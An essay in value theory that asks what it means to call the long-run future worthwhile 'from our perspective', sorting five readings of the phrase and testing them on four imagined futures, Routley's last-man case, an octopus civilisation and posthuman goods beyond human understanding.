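# Judging the Future from a Human Perspective

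## What it means to ask whether the future is worthwhile

Whether the long-run future is worth having is mainly a question in axiology, the part of ethics that deals with which outcomes are better than others. The British philosopher Derek Parfit took it up in 2011, asking whether the love and joy still to come will outweigh the suffering. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) recounts that Parfit leaned towards yes but claimed only that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, holds that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Both weigh things that any human reader would recognise as good or bad, which has led to a dispute over why human values should settle the question.

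The dispute can be reconstructed as an imagined exchange between two speakers. The first says that the future will lose its worth once humans have no interesting experiences left, because after people have had every insight and heard every kind of story, further centuries add nothing. The second objects that this considers only human minds. Minds beyond ours may come to exist and judge by standards that no human can comprehend, so we can conclude little about the worth of the whole future from humans running out of interesting experiences. The first answers that the claim was only about whether the future is worthwhile from our perspective.

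Others have written along similar lines. Yudkowsky (2002), in *fun theory*, asks whether we will ever run out of fun, and Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, calls worthwhile discoveries a scarce resource. On the other side, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) blame an anthropomorphic bias for our habit of picturing only human minds when the space of possible minds is vast. The essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* makes the stronger claim that as civilisations move away from humans as they are now, our ethical views stop applying to them at all. Its example is the murder of a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself. In the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* one participant says that human morality is better than an invented alien one only in the sense that it is ours. Another, replying to a different sceptic, says that a human brain is not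 competent to judge the entire future.

The first speaker seems to retreat to a claim that is easier to defend. Whether it is easier depends on what "from our perspective" means, and the phrase has at least five readings. But "worthwhile" is no clearer, and we need to clarify it before we can use those readings.

### Three questions in one word

A worthwhile future is one good enough, all things considered, to be worth bringing about or continuing. That leaves room for three different questions.

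One question is whether the future is good overall. Mogensen treats goodness in this sense as agent-neutral, meaning that it reflects no particular individual's perspective. He compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humans go extinct by some date. This is narrower than asking whether all of history, including the past, has been worth it. (Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon.) The narrower question suits the exchange because the first speaker's claim concerns only the next million years, which could add nothing even if history has been well worth having.

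Another question is whether the future is good for those living in it. Some writers treat this as part of the question of whether the future is good overall. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume for much of their argument that a state of the world is good if it is good for the individuals in it, and they add up welfare across those individuals. This is a substantive moral assumption because, as Mogensen notes, some people think that ecosystems or species have value in their own right. On such a view, a future could be good for every individual in it and still have lost something of value.

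We can also ask whether we have reason to bring the future about. Mogensen assumes that the value of outcomes bears on what we ought to do, but not that it is the only thing that does. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case in which something else plainly matters. A fleet of aliens is coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. The essay sides with the humans, because people have a right not to be killed. Someone could accept that the alien civilisation would be the better one and still think we had every reason to fight.

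The three answers all differ in a small case adapted from Mogensen. Afryea is deciding whether to have a child, Beom-seok. The numbers stand for how well each life goes as a whole, and any life above zero is worth living.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 5 | never exists |
| Child | 6 | 1 |
| Child, equal lives | 5 | 5 |

Having the child is good for everyone who will then exist. It is also better for Afryea than having none (6 against 5), so she has a self-interested reason to go ahead. But according to a well-known view, the procreation asymmetry, the outcome is not better overall. On this view, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

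The outcome with equal lives shows why. It differs from "No child" only by an added life worth living, so on this view it is not better than "No child". But it is better than "Child", because the same two people exist, the total is higher (10 against 7) and they share it equally. So if "Child" were better than "No child", the outcome with equal lives would be too, which contradicts this view.

The asymmetry is controversial. The philosopher John Broome, who developed much of this kind of reasoning, rejects the idea that added good lives are neutral. Still, the case shows the risk of exchanging one question for another. "Nothing interesting left" could mean that later centuries add no value to the world, that people will find them dull to live through, or that we have no reason to work for them. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

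### Standards and standpoints

A standard is the set of criteria by which someone judges a thing good or bad. A standpoint is the position from which they judge it, including who they are, when they live, and what they can see and understand. In ordinary speech, "perspective" can mean either.

Two parents sit side by side at a school concert. One listens for wrong notes and the other watches whether the children are enjoying themselves. They have nearly the same standpoint but apply different standards. A music teacher who later counts the wrong notes on a recording applies the first parent's standard from a different standpoint.

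Naming a standpoint does not tell us what counts as good. Paul Taylor, who argued that all living things have moral status, wrote in 1981 that from the perspective of the whole community of life, human extinction would probably meet with a hearty "Good riddance!" The community of life has no opinions, so it was Taylor, a human being, who chose and applied a standard on which the fate of every living thing counts. The same is true of broader standpoints. An essay on the wiki of LJUDMILA, a Slovenian association, asks whether a cosmic observer could object to a world without people on the ground that it would probably contain no art. Placing the observer outside the human species does not settle whether art matters, so someone still has to supply a standard for judging that.

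A judgment can also go wrong because of the standpoint it is made from, even when the standard is sound. The essay *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* imagines people today watching videos from a world a million years ahead and dismissing them as nonsense. The essay argues that this is a mistake, because the viewers have missed all the decisions that led there. They might need to work through those decisions in order, hear the arguments, and become clever enough to follow them before they could tell whether that world was good by their own standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar allowance in their standard, which is the set of moral preferences we would have after idealised reflection. For some people, that reflection could mean millions of years of philosophical discussion, while others might keep roughly the intuitions they have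 and only learn more facts.

A human standard, then, consists of criteria drawn from what humans care about, but nonhumans can meet it too. For example, a person who thinks pain is bad can apply that standard to an octopus.

### Value realism and its rivals

The second speaker worries that human standards might be inferior to others. Whether that worry makes sense depends on what a standard could be right or wrong about. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of the nature of claims about value and morality.

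Value realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them. If they are right, all of humanity could agree about what makes a future worthwhile and still be mistaken, and smarter minds might see the mistake. In his essay, Yudkowsky tries to show that a mind acceptable to us could keep finding new and absorbing problems forever, but he concedes that if morality is objective, "fun" may have little to do with what really matters.

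A dispositional theory of value ties value more closely to us. On this theory, what is valuable is whatever we would value under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and thinking clearly. We can still be wrong about what is valuable, since we may not be in those conditions now. But nothing could be valuable if we would remain indifferent to it even under those conditions. What is valuable therefore depends heavily on who "we" are.

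Relativists about value hold that things are good or bad only relative to the values of some person or group, and that no further fact makes one set of values correct. The participant who called human morality better only because it is ours took this view. For a relativist, a standard no human could comprehend would just be someone else's standard, and the second speaker would need to explain why its existence should trouble us.

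### Four futures

Abstract claims about "the future" are easy to agree with but hard to test, so it helps to apply them to specific futures. The four below differ in whether humans could understand what happens in them, whether their inhabitants descend from us, and whether anything in them has experiences.

The first speaker fears the *repetitive future*, in which human lives go on and people are contented, but nothing new that merits human interest remains. Something like this appears in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where a character called Peer lives on as software. He has spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory. Now he carves table legs. He has 162,329 in his warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* calls the passage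 horrifying, because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones did not. Some commenters disagreed, and one saw nothing wrong with the leg carving.

Another commenter pointed out that Peer may not have run out of better things to do, because a program changes his vocation at random. The inhabitants of the repetitive future have certainly run out. They have exhausted the existing libraries and every kind of work, problem and adventure that a human mind could find worth its attention. The Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers this stronger sense of running out for art. Trivial variation does not count as new. *In Praise of Boredom*, a companion piece to *Complex Novelty*, gives the example of replaying one level of a video game forever with the pixels in slightly different colours. Running out does not make the inhabitants unhappy, and they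 enjoy cooking, falling in love and telling stories very like earlier ones.

In the *descendant future*, beings who grew out of us pursue projects we could not understand. People might first copy their minds into computers, keeping much the same personalities and virtual bodies. Later generations might enlarge their memories, and still later ones might acquire new senses or merge with one another. At each step, those involved would discuss the change and accept it for reasons that seemed good at the time. After a million years, the result could be what the essay on radically alien futures calls a galaxy-being. Some of its activities would have begun as our own science, teaching or friendship, but we would not understand them if we saw them. Whether such beings count as human is partly an ethical question. Mogensen observes that anyone who wants to conserve humanity as it exists will probably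 say no, while anyone who cares about how values develop may accept very strange successors, provided that they "become alien for the right reasons".

The *unrelated future* is just as far beyond our understanding, and its inhabitants are conscious too, but they inherited neither our lives nor our values. They might be extraterrestrials who reach Earth long after humans have died out, or artificial minds that owe nothing to human concerns. *Should The Future Be Human?* tells an optimistic story about a similar future, in which our successors' art would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman, and we could not follow their philosophical questions. But those successors include cyborgs and remember humanity fondly, whereas the unrelated future has neither link to us. We also assume that nobody killed us to make room for it, so that the wrong of killing does not affect how we judge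 what came afterwards.

Finally, there is the *mindless future*, in which machinery fills the universe and nothing has any experience. The picture comes from the same essay's pessimistic story, in which a machine built to make paperclips spreads as a cloud of tiny robots and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no art and no interest in philosophy, and it erases the records of human history because they are made of usable atoms. The mindless future, like the unrelated one, leaves out the killing, and the machinery spreads after humans have gone. This future need not be simple. A participant in the discussion of human morals objected to calling a paperclip future dull, because it might involve fusion power, space travel and the dismantling of planets. All of that can happen in the mindless future without anything experiencing it.

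## Five meanings of "from our perspective"

When the first speaker says that the future would stop being worthwhile "from our perspective", the phrase could mean any of five things:

1. *The judging reading.* Humans are the ones making the judgment.
2. *The standard reading.* The judgment uses a human standard.
3. *The source reading.* Things have value only because humans value them.
4. *The benefit reading.* The claim is about whether the future is good for humans.
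5. *The loyalty reading.* Our loyalty to humanity gives us reasons to want some futures and not others.

A sentence such as "From our perspective, the Devil's Hole pupfish is worth saving" can be true on one of these readings and false on another. The pupfish is about the size of a thumb and lives in a desert pool. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), the environmental philosopher Callicott describes how Edwin Pister, a biologist at the California Department of Fish and Game, fought to save it when farming businesses were pumping away its groundwater. He and his allies took the case to the US Supreme Court and won. Even his colleagues kept asking him what good the fish was, and he eventually started answering, "What good are you?" The fish was too small to eat or to catch for sport. Its kidneys cope with water several times saltier than the sea, so studying them might have helped doctors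 understand kidney disease, but Pister wanted to save the fish because he thought he had a moral responsibility to.

Suppose the pupfish's kidneys turn out to be useless to medicine and nobody would miss the fish. Then the sentence is false on the benefit reading, because saving the pupfish does nothing for humans. It can still be true on the standard reading, because humans may care whether a species survives even if it is not useful.

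### Human-generated and human-centred value

Environmental ethicists drew many of these distinctions while asking whether nature could matter for its own sake if humans are the ones who think it does. Callicott thinks it could. He treats "value" primarily as a verb. We value things much as we desire them, and if nobody valued anything, nothing would be valuable. But we can value something as a means, like a shovel, or for its own sake, like Pister's fish. So value can be human-generated, in that it comes from human valuing, without being human-centred, which would mean that everything else matters only for what it does for humans.

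In *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, the blogger KBJ (2008) quotes a similar, earlier argument of Callicott's that if we can value people for their own sake, we can value land in the same way. KBJ argues that even a subjectivist, who thinks that value depends on someone's attitudes, can distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic value. Paul Taylor made a similar distinction in his 1981 article. He wrote that humans must do the valuing, but that the value they ascribe to animals and plants "is not human value", because it does not derive from human well-being.

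This leaves a gap in the source reading, because even if value depends on valuers, it depends on *humans* only if no one else values anything. Callicott reports the philosopher Holmes Rolston's objection that lemurs value their own lives, as their behavior shows, although they cannot reflect on it. Rolston thinks the same is true of plants, which compete for light, poison their rivals and defend their lives without being conscious. Callicott finds this persuasive, but he adds that Rolston's argument would not apply if all life vanished and left only stars and rocks, because nothing would be left to value itself.

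The difficulty arises even if we set plants aside. If lemurs can value things, so can extraterrestrials, and a future without humans could still contain beings that value things.

### The last man

The best-known test of these distinctions comes from the philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan). Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, traces it to a 1973 paper. In this thought experiment, the last person alive after the collapse of the world system sets about painlessly killing every animal and plant he can.

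Routley was attacking a principle he took to be central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. He argued that if this principle is correct, the last man does nothing wrong. But the last man does do something wrong, so the principle is not correct.

Lamb points out that the case does not, on its own, show that living things have intrinsic value, and that Routley's 1973 paper did not mention intrinsic value. The case does rule out the explanation that the last man's act is wrong because it destroys things people will need, since there will be no people.

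Don Mannison, an early critic, accepted the first premise but was unconvinced by the second. He held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values", and he asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share Routley's intuition. A survey showing that most people condemn the last man would not settle whether they are right to. The challenge is fair, and the case is much more useful for finding out what someone already believes than for changing their mind.

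Routley added a second case, the last people, because one might also condemn the last man only for seeming to kill for fun. The last people are numerous and know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They do this for ordinary reasons, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep busy so that they do not dwell on their coming extinction. Routley thought they still behave badly. Lamb observes that this case, unlike the first, lets us weigh the value of the living world against real, if temporary, gains to people.

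The five readings come apart here.

On the judging reading, we learn only that whoever condemns the last man is human. The last man is human too, and he may approve of what he is doing.

On the benefit reading, killing the forests is unobjectionable, because no human loses anything when the last man does it, and the last people benefit. Loyalty gives a similar result. If clearing the forests keeps the last people from despair, loyalty to one's fellow humans is a reason to help. Loyalty would be a reason against clearing them only if we also owe something to the dead, many of whom wanted wild places to outlast them.

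On the standard reading, the answer depends on what the human standard contains, and people disagree about that. Lamb finds a forerunner of Routley's case in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* of 1903. Moore imagined two worlds that no human being could ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. By 1942 he had changed his mind, and held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is experiencing something. Moore reached both views as a human being thinking about what matters. On his earlier view, the last man does harm if he ruins a beautiful landscape that nobody will ever see. On his later view, a forest containing nothing that can feel would add no value, so felling it would remove none.

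The source reading depends on when the valuing has to happen. If a thing has value only while some human is valuing it, the forests lose all their value when the last man dies, so destroying them deprives the later world of nothing valuable. But perhaps we can value now what will exist then. An introductory text on environmental ethics, also called *The Last Man*, argues for this with a variant in which the last person is about to destroy the last redwood for fun. It compares our position to that of a parent buying life insurance. If the agent objected that the parent will be dead when the money is paid, and so will not care, the parent could reply that it matters *now* what happens to the children later. In the same way, we can judge now that the redwood would deserve respect even when nobody is left to respect it.

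The comparison shows that we can value what happens after we die. It gives less support to the claim that a redwood is worth valuing once we are gone. The children will be there to enjoy the money, whereas the tree enjoys nothing, and someone who agrees with the later Moore will think this is the difference that matters.

### From human judges to human values

The judging reading is obviously true, because every judgment we make about the future is a human judgment. Frederick Ferré used the term "perspectival anthropocentrism" for the fact that humans cannot help judging as humans. This fact alone does not show that value itself is relative to humans.

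This does not follow. Humans do all the astronomy that we know of. They build the telescopes, choose which stars to look at, invent the units and make typically human mistakes. But Jupiter would have the same mass if no one had ever measured it, and a claim about its mass is not a claim about people. We cannot learn what a judgment is about, or what makes it true, from knowing who makes it.

The parallel shows that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true. A relativist can say that astronomers have a planet to be right or wrong about, while people who make value judgments have nothing comparable. That is a new premise, which realists deny, and pointing out that we are human is not enough to establish it.

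The slide is easy to make. Lamb quotes the Australian philosopher John Passmore, who wrote in 1974 that an ethic dealing with the land would obviously be about human behaviour, but would also "have to be justified by reference to human interests". The first claim is obvious, but it doesn't support the second, which is a large claim about what matters.

Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), tried to write down the whole argument that people who reason this way seem to have in mind. In slightly simplified form, it goes:

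- A. Valuers' preferences determine what has value.
- B. Valuers' interests determine their preferences.
- C. Valuers are humans.
- D. Therefore, human interests determine what has value.

The argument is valid, at least if "determine" means the same thing throughout. The Routleys have a small complaint about A, since a person can prefer something they value less, but they think rewording A in terms of what people value would fix it. C looks false, because some valuers may not be human. We could replace "humans" with "persons", but then the conclusion would cover any extraterrestrials who are persons, and would no longer be about humans in particular.

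The Routleys mainly criticize B. They compare it with a familiar argument for egoism, which holds that because people always act on their own preferences, they always act in their own interests. But a preference can be mine without being for my benefit, as when I give up something I need so that a friend can have it. Groups can also have preferences that don't serve their own interests. Humans alive today would benefit from plentiful oil and whale meat and from strip-mining the wilderness, yet some campaign against all of this, and not only for the sake of future humans.

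A defender of B might answer that a campaigner who protects a wilderness she will never visit must get something out of it, if only the satisfaction of knowing that it exists, and so has an interest in it. But "interest" then means anything a person values. This makes B true by definition, and D amounts to saying that what valuers value determines what has value. Passmore's opponents could accept that without giving up anything. The argument is persuasive because it uses the broad sense of "interest" in the premise and the narrow sense in the conclusion.

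To get from the judging reading to the source reading, a defender would need to show that things are valuable because they are valued, and that only human valuing counts. Dispositional theories offer a version of the first claim, but their proponents then have to specify who "we" are. Even both claims together would not establish the benefit reading because, as Callicott argues, humans can value things that do nothing for them.

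To reach the benefit reading, a defender would have to claim that human benefit is the only thing valuable for its own sake. The Routleys raise a dilemma for anyone who says that things are valuable only as means to human benefit, by asking why human benefit is itself valuable. If it is valuable as a means to something else, the same question arises about that further thing. If it is valuable for its own sake, the defender already accepts that something can be valuable apart from its usefulness to humans, and must explain why only human benefit is valuable in this way. Passmore's explanation was that humans produce civilisation and culture. But then civilisation and culture must be valuable in themselves, and it is hard to see why it should matter which species produced them.

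A defender also can't settle the matter by defining "valuable" as "beneficial to some human". As the Routleys point out, someone could in the same way define value as whatever benefits white male humans.

### The readings applied to the four futures

The table shows whether each of the four futures is worthwhile "from our perspective" under each reading. "Open" means that the answer depends on a further premise. In the row for the loyalty reading, "yes" means that loyalty gives us a reason to bring that future about, and "no" means that it doesn't. The row for the standard reading assumes that everything people care about for its own sake involves some experience, as the later Moore thought.

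| Reading | Repetitive future | Descendant future | Unrelated future | Mindless future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | Open: we and its inhabitants can both judge it, and may disagree | Open: we can judge it, but we have not said by what standard | Open: its inhabitants are not human, but we can still judge it | Open: nobody there can judge it, but we can |
| Standard | Open: it has love and contentment, but how much does novelty matter? | Open: do its projects contain anything we care about? | Open: are its inhabitants' lives good by our criteria? | No: nobody experiences anything |
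| Source | Open: its inhabitants value their lives, but we may not, so whose valuing counts? | Open: do the descendants count as human, or is it enough that we value them now? | Open: no humans are there to value it, but is it enough that we value it now? | Open: nobody there values anything, but could we value the machinery now? |
| Benefit | Yes: people are contented and enjoy their lives | Open: do the descendants count as human? | No: no humans are left to benefit | No: nobody is left to benefit |
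| Loyalty | Yes: its inhabitants are our fellow humans | Open: does loyalty extend to what humans turn into? | No: its inhabitants have no tie to us | No: nobody is there to be loyal to |

Thirteen of the twenty cells are open, so saying "from our perspective" settles much less than it seems to.

The benefit and loyalty readings give the most verdicts, but they do not distinguish the unrelated future, a galaxy of flourishing strangers, from the mindless one, a galaxy of machinery that feels nothing. The "no" in those cells means only that humans gain nothing, or that loyalty gives us no reason to act. It does not mean that the future is bad. The standard reading can distinguish the two futures because the strangers may have something we care about, while the machinery is assumed in that row to have nothing we care about.

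The column for the repetitive future poses a problem for the first speaker's claim that such a future would not be worthwhile. On the benefit and loyalty readings it *is* worthwhile, or at least worth working for. The first speaker could dispute the benefit verdict by arguing that a life without discovery goes badly even for someone who enjoys it, as some readers feel about Peer and his table legs. Otherwise, the first speaker's best option is to adopt the standard reading and add that novelty matters so much to us that love and contentment cannot make up for its absence. But a human standard can approve of minds that are not human. So even if the first speaker is right about the repetitive future, some futures could still be worthwhile after humans have run out of interesting experiences.

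### A civilisation of octopuses

On a very narrow reading of "from our perspective", nothing that happens after humans die out can count. In one online discussion, a commenter imagined octopuses that have become as intelligent as people and share some of our values. After humans die out, the octopuses build an advanced civilisation with art, music and science that we would recognise. The commenter held that this future would be great for the octopuses but would contain nothing of value as far as human values were concerned, because no humans would be around to value it.

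This verdict comes from adding two restrictions to the source reading, that the valuers must be human and that they must be alive at the time. It does not come from applying a human standard, because by most human standards a civilisation with art, music and science has much that is valuable, and the commenter chose those examples because we care about them. The octopuses could value their own music if valuers didn't have to be human, and we could value it now if they didn't have to be alive at the time, as the parent values the children's security.

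Another participant rejected the verdict. If a switch decided whether the octopus civilisation would arise after our extinction or no advanced civilisation would ever exist again, this participant would choose the octopuses, and would even give something up to do so. The participant then compared the octopuses with our own descendants after millions of years of gradual change. If those descendants resemble us no more closely than the octopuses do, the only remaining difference is that they came from us. Anyone who thinks this difference matters a great deal is relying on the loyalty reading, and would need to argue for it.

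One participant on the narrower side of the exchange gave a different reason. They replied that descent counts for something, but that what mainly matters is how closely a future resembles one's current values, and whether one could live in it and find it fun. They added that a future that starts from octopuses will probably resemble our values much less than one that starts from humans. That may well be right, but resemblance comes in degrees, and it doesn't depend on whether any humans are alive to notice it. If resemblance is what matters, a civilisation that shares some of our values, and makes music we would recognise as music, has to be worth something.

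## The objection that some goods lie beyond human understanding

The octopus civilisation was an easy case, because we would recognise its music as music. The second speaker is worried about minds whose projects we would not recognise as anything at all. We can write the worry as an argument:

1. Human minds can reach only a small part of the possible ways of living, thinking and feeling.
2. Some of what lies outside that part is very valuable.
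3. When humans judge a future, they leave out any value that their minds cannot reach.
4. Therefore, a human verdict on the future may be badly wrong.

The conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because it leaves open whether the verdict is too favorable or too unfavorable. The argument works equally well if "terrible" replaces "valuable" in premise 2, since a mind capable of joys we cannot feel might also be capable of torments we cannot feel. Premise 3 is also open to question, because a person can allow for a good without being able to picture it, much as an insurer sets money aside for accidents nobody has thought of.

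### The case for unknown goods

Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defends the first two premises. He calls a being posthuman if it has at least one capacity far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. The capacities he has in mind are staying healthy, thinking (which for him includes appreciating music and humour) and responding emotionally. He argues that the range of ways of being open to someone with posthuman capacities is enormously larger than the human range, because a longer life can take more courses and a more powerful mind can think more thoughts and follow more kinds of music. He sees no reason, apart from a lack of imagination, to suppose that the human range already contains all the best ones.

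He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who lives on the mountainside climbs to the ridge and sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores them, the tribe can reasonably suppose that the lands beyond the ridge hold enormously valuable resources.

The unexplored range is so large that we should expect it to contain great evils as well as great goods. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. This does not hurt his argument, which requires only that some posthuman lives would be very good, so that we could aim for those. The second speaker's argument requires more, because whether a future is worthwhile depends on which lives its inhabitants actually lead, and we cannot learn that from the range of possible lives. The tribe also has an advantage over us, since it already drinks water and burns wood and so knows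 that a lake and a forest are worth having.

Bostrom also tries to describe a posthuman life from the inside. You have just turned 170 and feel stronger than ever. You have invented new art forms, and you listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". You and your friends speak a language that grew out of English and use it to share thoughts and feelings that no unaltered human could have. You play a game that mixes dance, humour and virtual reality and is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman life trails off beyond roughly this point.

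In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg suggests that value may have emerged in steps. The universe began as plasma. Complex life perhaps brought a little value, consciousness brought pleasure and pain, and brains like ours brought justice and moral thought. Sandberg sees no reason why the process should stop with us. In a hundred million years, there might be a new kind of value that matters more than all the earlier kinds combined. We may be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value and doesn't know that awareness is possible. If so, he thinks, we have no idea how best to organise the universe.

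The comparison is limited because slime has no opinions about value to correct, and because we are the ones who rank awareness above photosynthesis. The series also has only a few steps, chosen by the beings who arrived last. Each step adds a new kind of value without removing the earlier ones, so pain was still bad after justice appeared. If the pattern holds, a new kind of value might one day outweigh the ones we know, but we have no reason to think that the old ones would turn out to be worthless. Even on Sandberg's picture, pain would still count against a future that was full of it.

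### Unimagined, ungraspable and unendorsable goods

A good could be "beyond human understanding" in at least three ways:

- An *unimagined* good is one that nobody has thought of yet, though people as they are now could appreciate it. Chess was like this before someone invented it.
- An *ungraspable* good is one that no unaltered human brain can take in, though we would value it if our minds grew enough.
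- An *unendorsable* good is one that we would never come to value, however much we learned and however far our minds and sympathies grew, and that is good all the same.

Bostrom's examples are either unimagined or ungraspable goods. The posthuman game is unimagined, and we could perhaps enjoy a simple version now if somebody designed one. The language is ungraspable because it expresses thoughts we cannot think. The new emotions he describes are also ungraspable, since he thinks there may be states of mind that our species never evolved the machinery to feel. Young children find it hard to understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love, and we may be like them in failing to understand what posthumans could feel.

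The comparison works because children grow up and learn why adults value these things. Bostrom suggests that "we would recognize" some of the new emotions "as extremely valuable if we became acquainted with them". He calls his position a conservative extension of traditional values and draws on David Lewis's version of the dispositional theory of value.

Examples like these cannot show that there are unendorsable goods, because they persuade us only by suggesting that someone like us would come to endorse the good. If every child grew up, fell in love and still found love pointless, we would have no reason to call love a great good, let alone one too deep for us to understand.

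### What could count as evidence for an unendorsable good?

The philosopher David Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body without losing the ability to make more. If mental states depend on physical states, but nobody can work out the mental states from the physical ones, the agent could never predict what it would believe or want after its next change, or rule out losing a desire it now has. It would have no use for concepts like belief and desire, and we could not understand it in those terms.

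Roden offers this case as a warning that our ideas about minds may not apply to minds very unlike ours, and he allows that nothing much like it may be possible in a world like ours. But if we did meet a hyperplastic agent, our failure to interpret it would not show that we had found a good we could not endorse. We would still need some reason to think that what the agent does is good. An agent with no use for the idea of wanting may not even have a welfare in any sense we know.

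Roden also asks whether we can even think of an agent that we could not recognise as one, and a similar puzzle arises for value. If our tests for agency miss hyperplastic agents, then the concept of agency must cover things that we cannot identify as agents. But it seems absurd that a concept could apply to things to which nobody could ever apply it. A value realist might reply that "good" can do this, just as "prime" can apply to a number too long for anyone to write down, even if nobody ever checks. But we already understand what makes such a number prime, which is that nothing divides it except one and itself. The realist would have to explain what makes a thing good when we could never endorse it, and that explanation could never persuade us to endorse it.

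Suppose that much wiser beings, who are right about everything we can check, tell us that one of their activities is supremely good. We might well believe them. Trusting good judges is part of how humans decide what to value, so in believing them we would be endorsing the activity on their word.

Some writers ask us to act for goods of this kind. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) discusses Ted Chu's book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, in which Chu calls on humanity to create omniscient, non-biological "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward across the universe. For Chu, human happiness is worth pursuing only as a contribution to this larger purpose, and the outcome would be far beyond our understanding. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it does not serve, even indirectly, any value they already have. He also doubts that it is coherent to say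 the goal could bind us regardless of what we care about.

A realist can reply that Blackford is asking what we have reason to do, while the second speaker is asking what would be good. A universe of cosmic beings could be very good even if nobody had a duty to create it. But this reply gives us no evidence that it would be good. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, similarly objects to the argument that we should become posthuman because it would be so beneficial. People are supposed to endorse the reasons the argument gives, so it needs standards that hold for both humans and posthumans. Vaccari thinks that attempts to supply them fail, which leaves posthumanity "an unintelligible concept with no moral force". That description seems too harsh for the goods Bostrom describes, which we can partly understand, but it fits unendorsable goods. Those may exist if value realism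 is true, but we have no way to find evidence for them.

### Agar on what each species properly values

One reply to the second speaker accepts that posthumans would value strange things but denies that this shows anything wrong with human judgments. The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is now possible. He defends *species-relativism*, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of existing that have no value for members of another. If he is right, leaving out what only posthumans properly value does not make a human judgment defective.

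Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs how Agar gets from this view to his opposition to radical enhancement. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human, and whose ways of existing may therefore lack value for humans, so we should not pursue it. The post notes that species-relativism, like cultural relativism, must explain why we shouldn't switch perspectives when something lacks value from one but has it from another. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures, though he allows that different species may share some morally important experiences, such as pain.

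Blackford doubts that the species boundary matters this much. Agar takes a species to be a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create such a barrier to breeding. Blackford replies that people who never aged might tend to marry one another, much as wealthy people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the human breeding population. He also doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. The values we do share may include a dislike of our own limits, in which case they would not give us a reason to stay as we are.

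Bostrom considers a similar objection that compares humans to plants. It would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover is already doing as well as a plant can. Perhaps it would be no better for a human to become posthuman. Bostrom replies that people differ from plants because what is good for a person depends partly on what she is interested in, or would be interested in under certain conditions, and she may be interested in becoming something else. She has a reason to sleep as long as she is human, but this doesn't give her a reason to avoid becoming a being that needs no sleep.

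Even if Agar is right about species, his view does not answer the second speaker, because it concerns what has value *for humans*. If posthumans properly value their own ways of existing, something in their future is good for them, and we cannot ignore this in judging whether the future is good overall. We already count what is good for a bat without wanting to live like one. Agar's view bears more directly on what humans have reason to work for.

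According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar also relies on the precautionary principle, on which we should not pursue a policy that might lead to a particularly bad outcome, even an unlikely one. The post follows Neil Manson in treating the principle as a template in which we have to specify what counts as damage, how well we must know that the activity is linked to it, and what remedy to apply. The principle counts against radical enhancement if the damage is losing what humans value, but in favour of it if the damage is missing goods greater than any we have known. So it cannot settle the dispute unless we have already decided how much weight to give unknown goods.

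### Judges who have lived both lives

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a difficulty for premise 2. As Blackford explains, Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives us knowledge we can get only by having it and changes the standards by which we evaluate it. Having a child is an everyday example. People deciding whether to become parents do not know what it will be like for them, and if they go ahead, they will come to care about different things. Paul asks whether they should go by the preferences they have now or the ones they will have afterwards.

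Becoming posthuman would surely be transformative in this sense. If so, the second speaker cannot tell us that a particular posthuman experience is very valuable, nor can the first tell us that it is not. Ordinary transformative choices are easier because other people have already made them. Someone who wants to be a doctor has met doctors and has some idea of what they care about. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so there are no role models. Blackford borrows Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. Training as a doctor is an aspiration, whereas radical enhancement would be more like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but much riskier.

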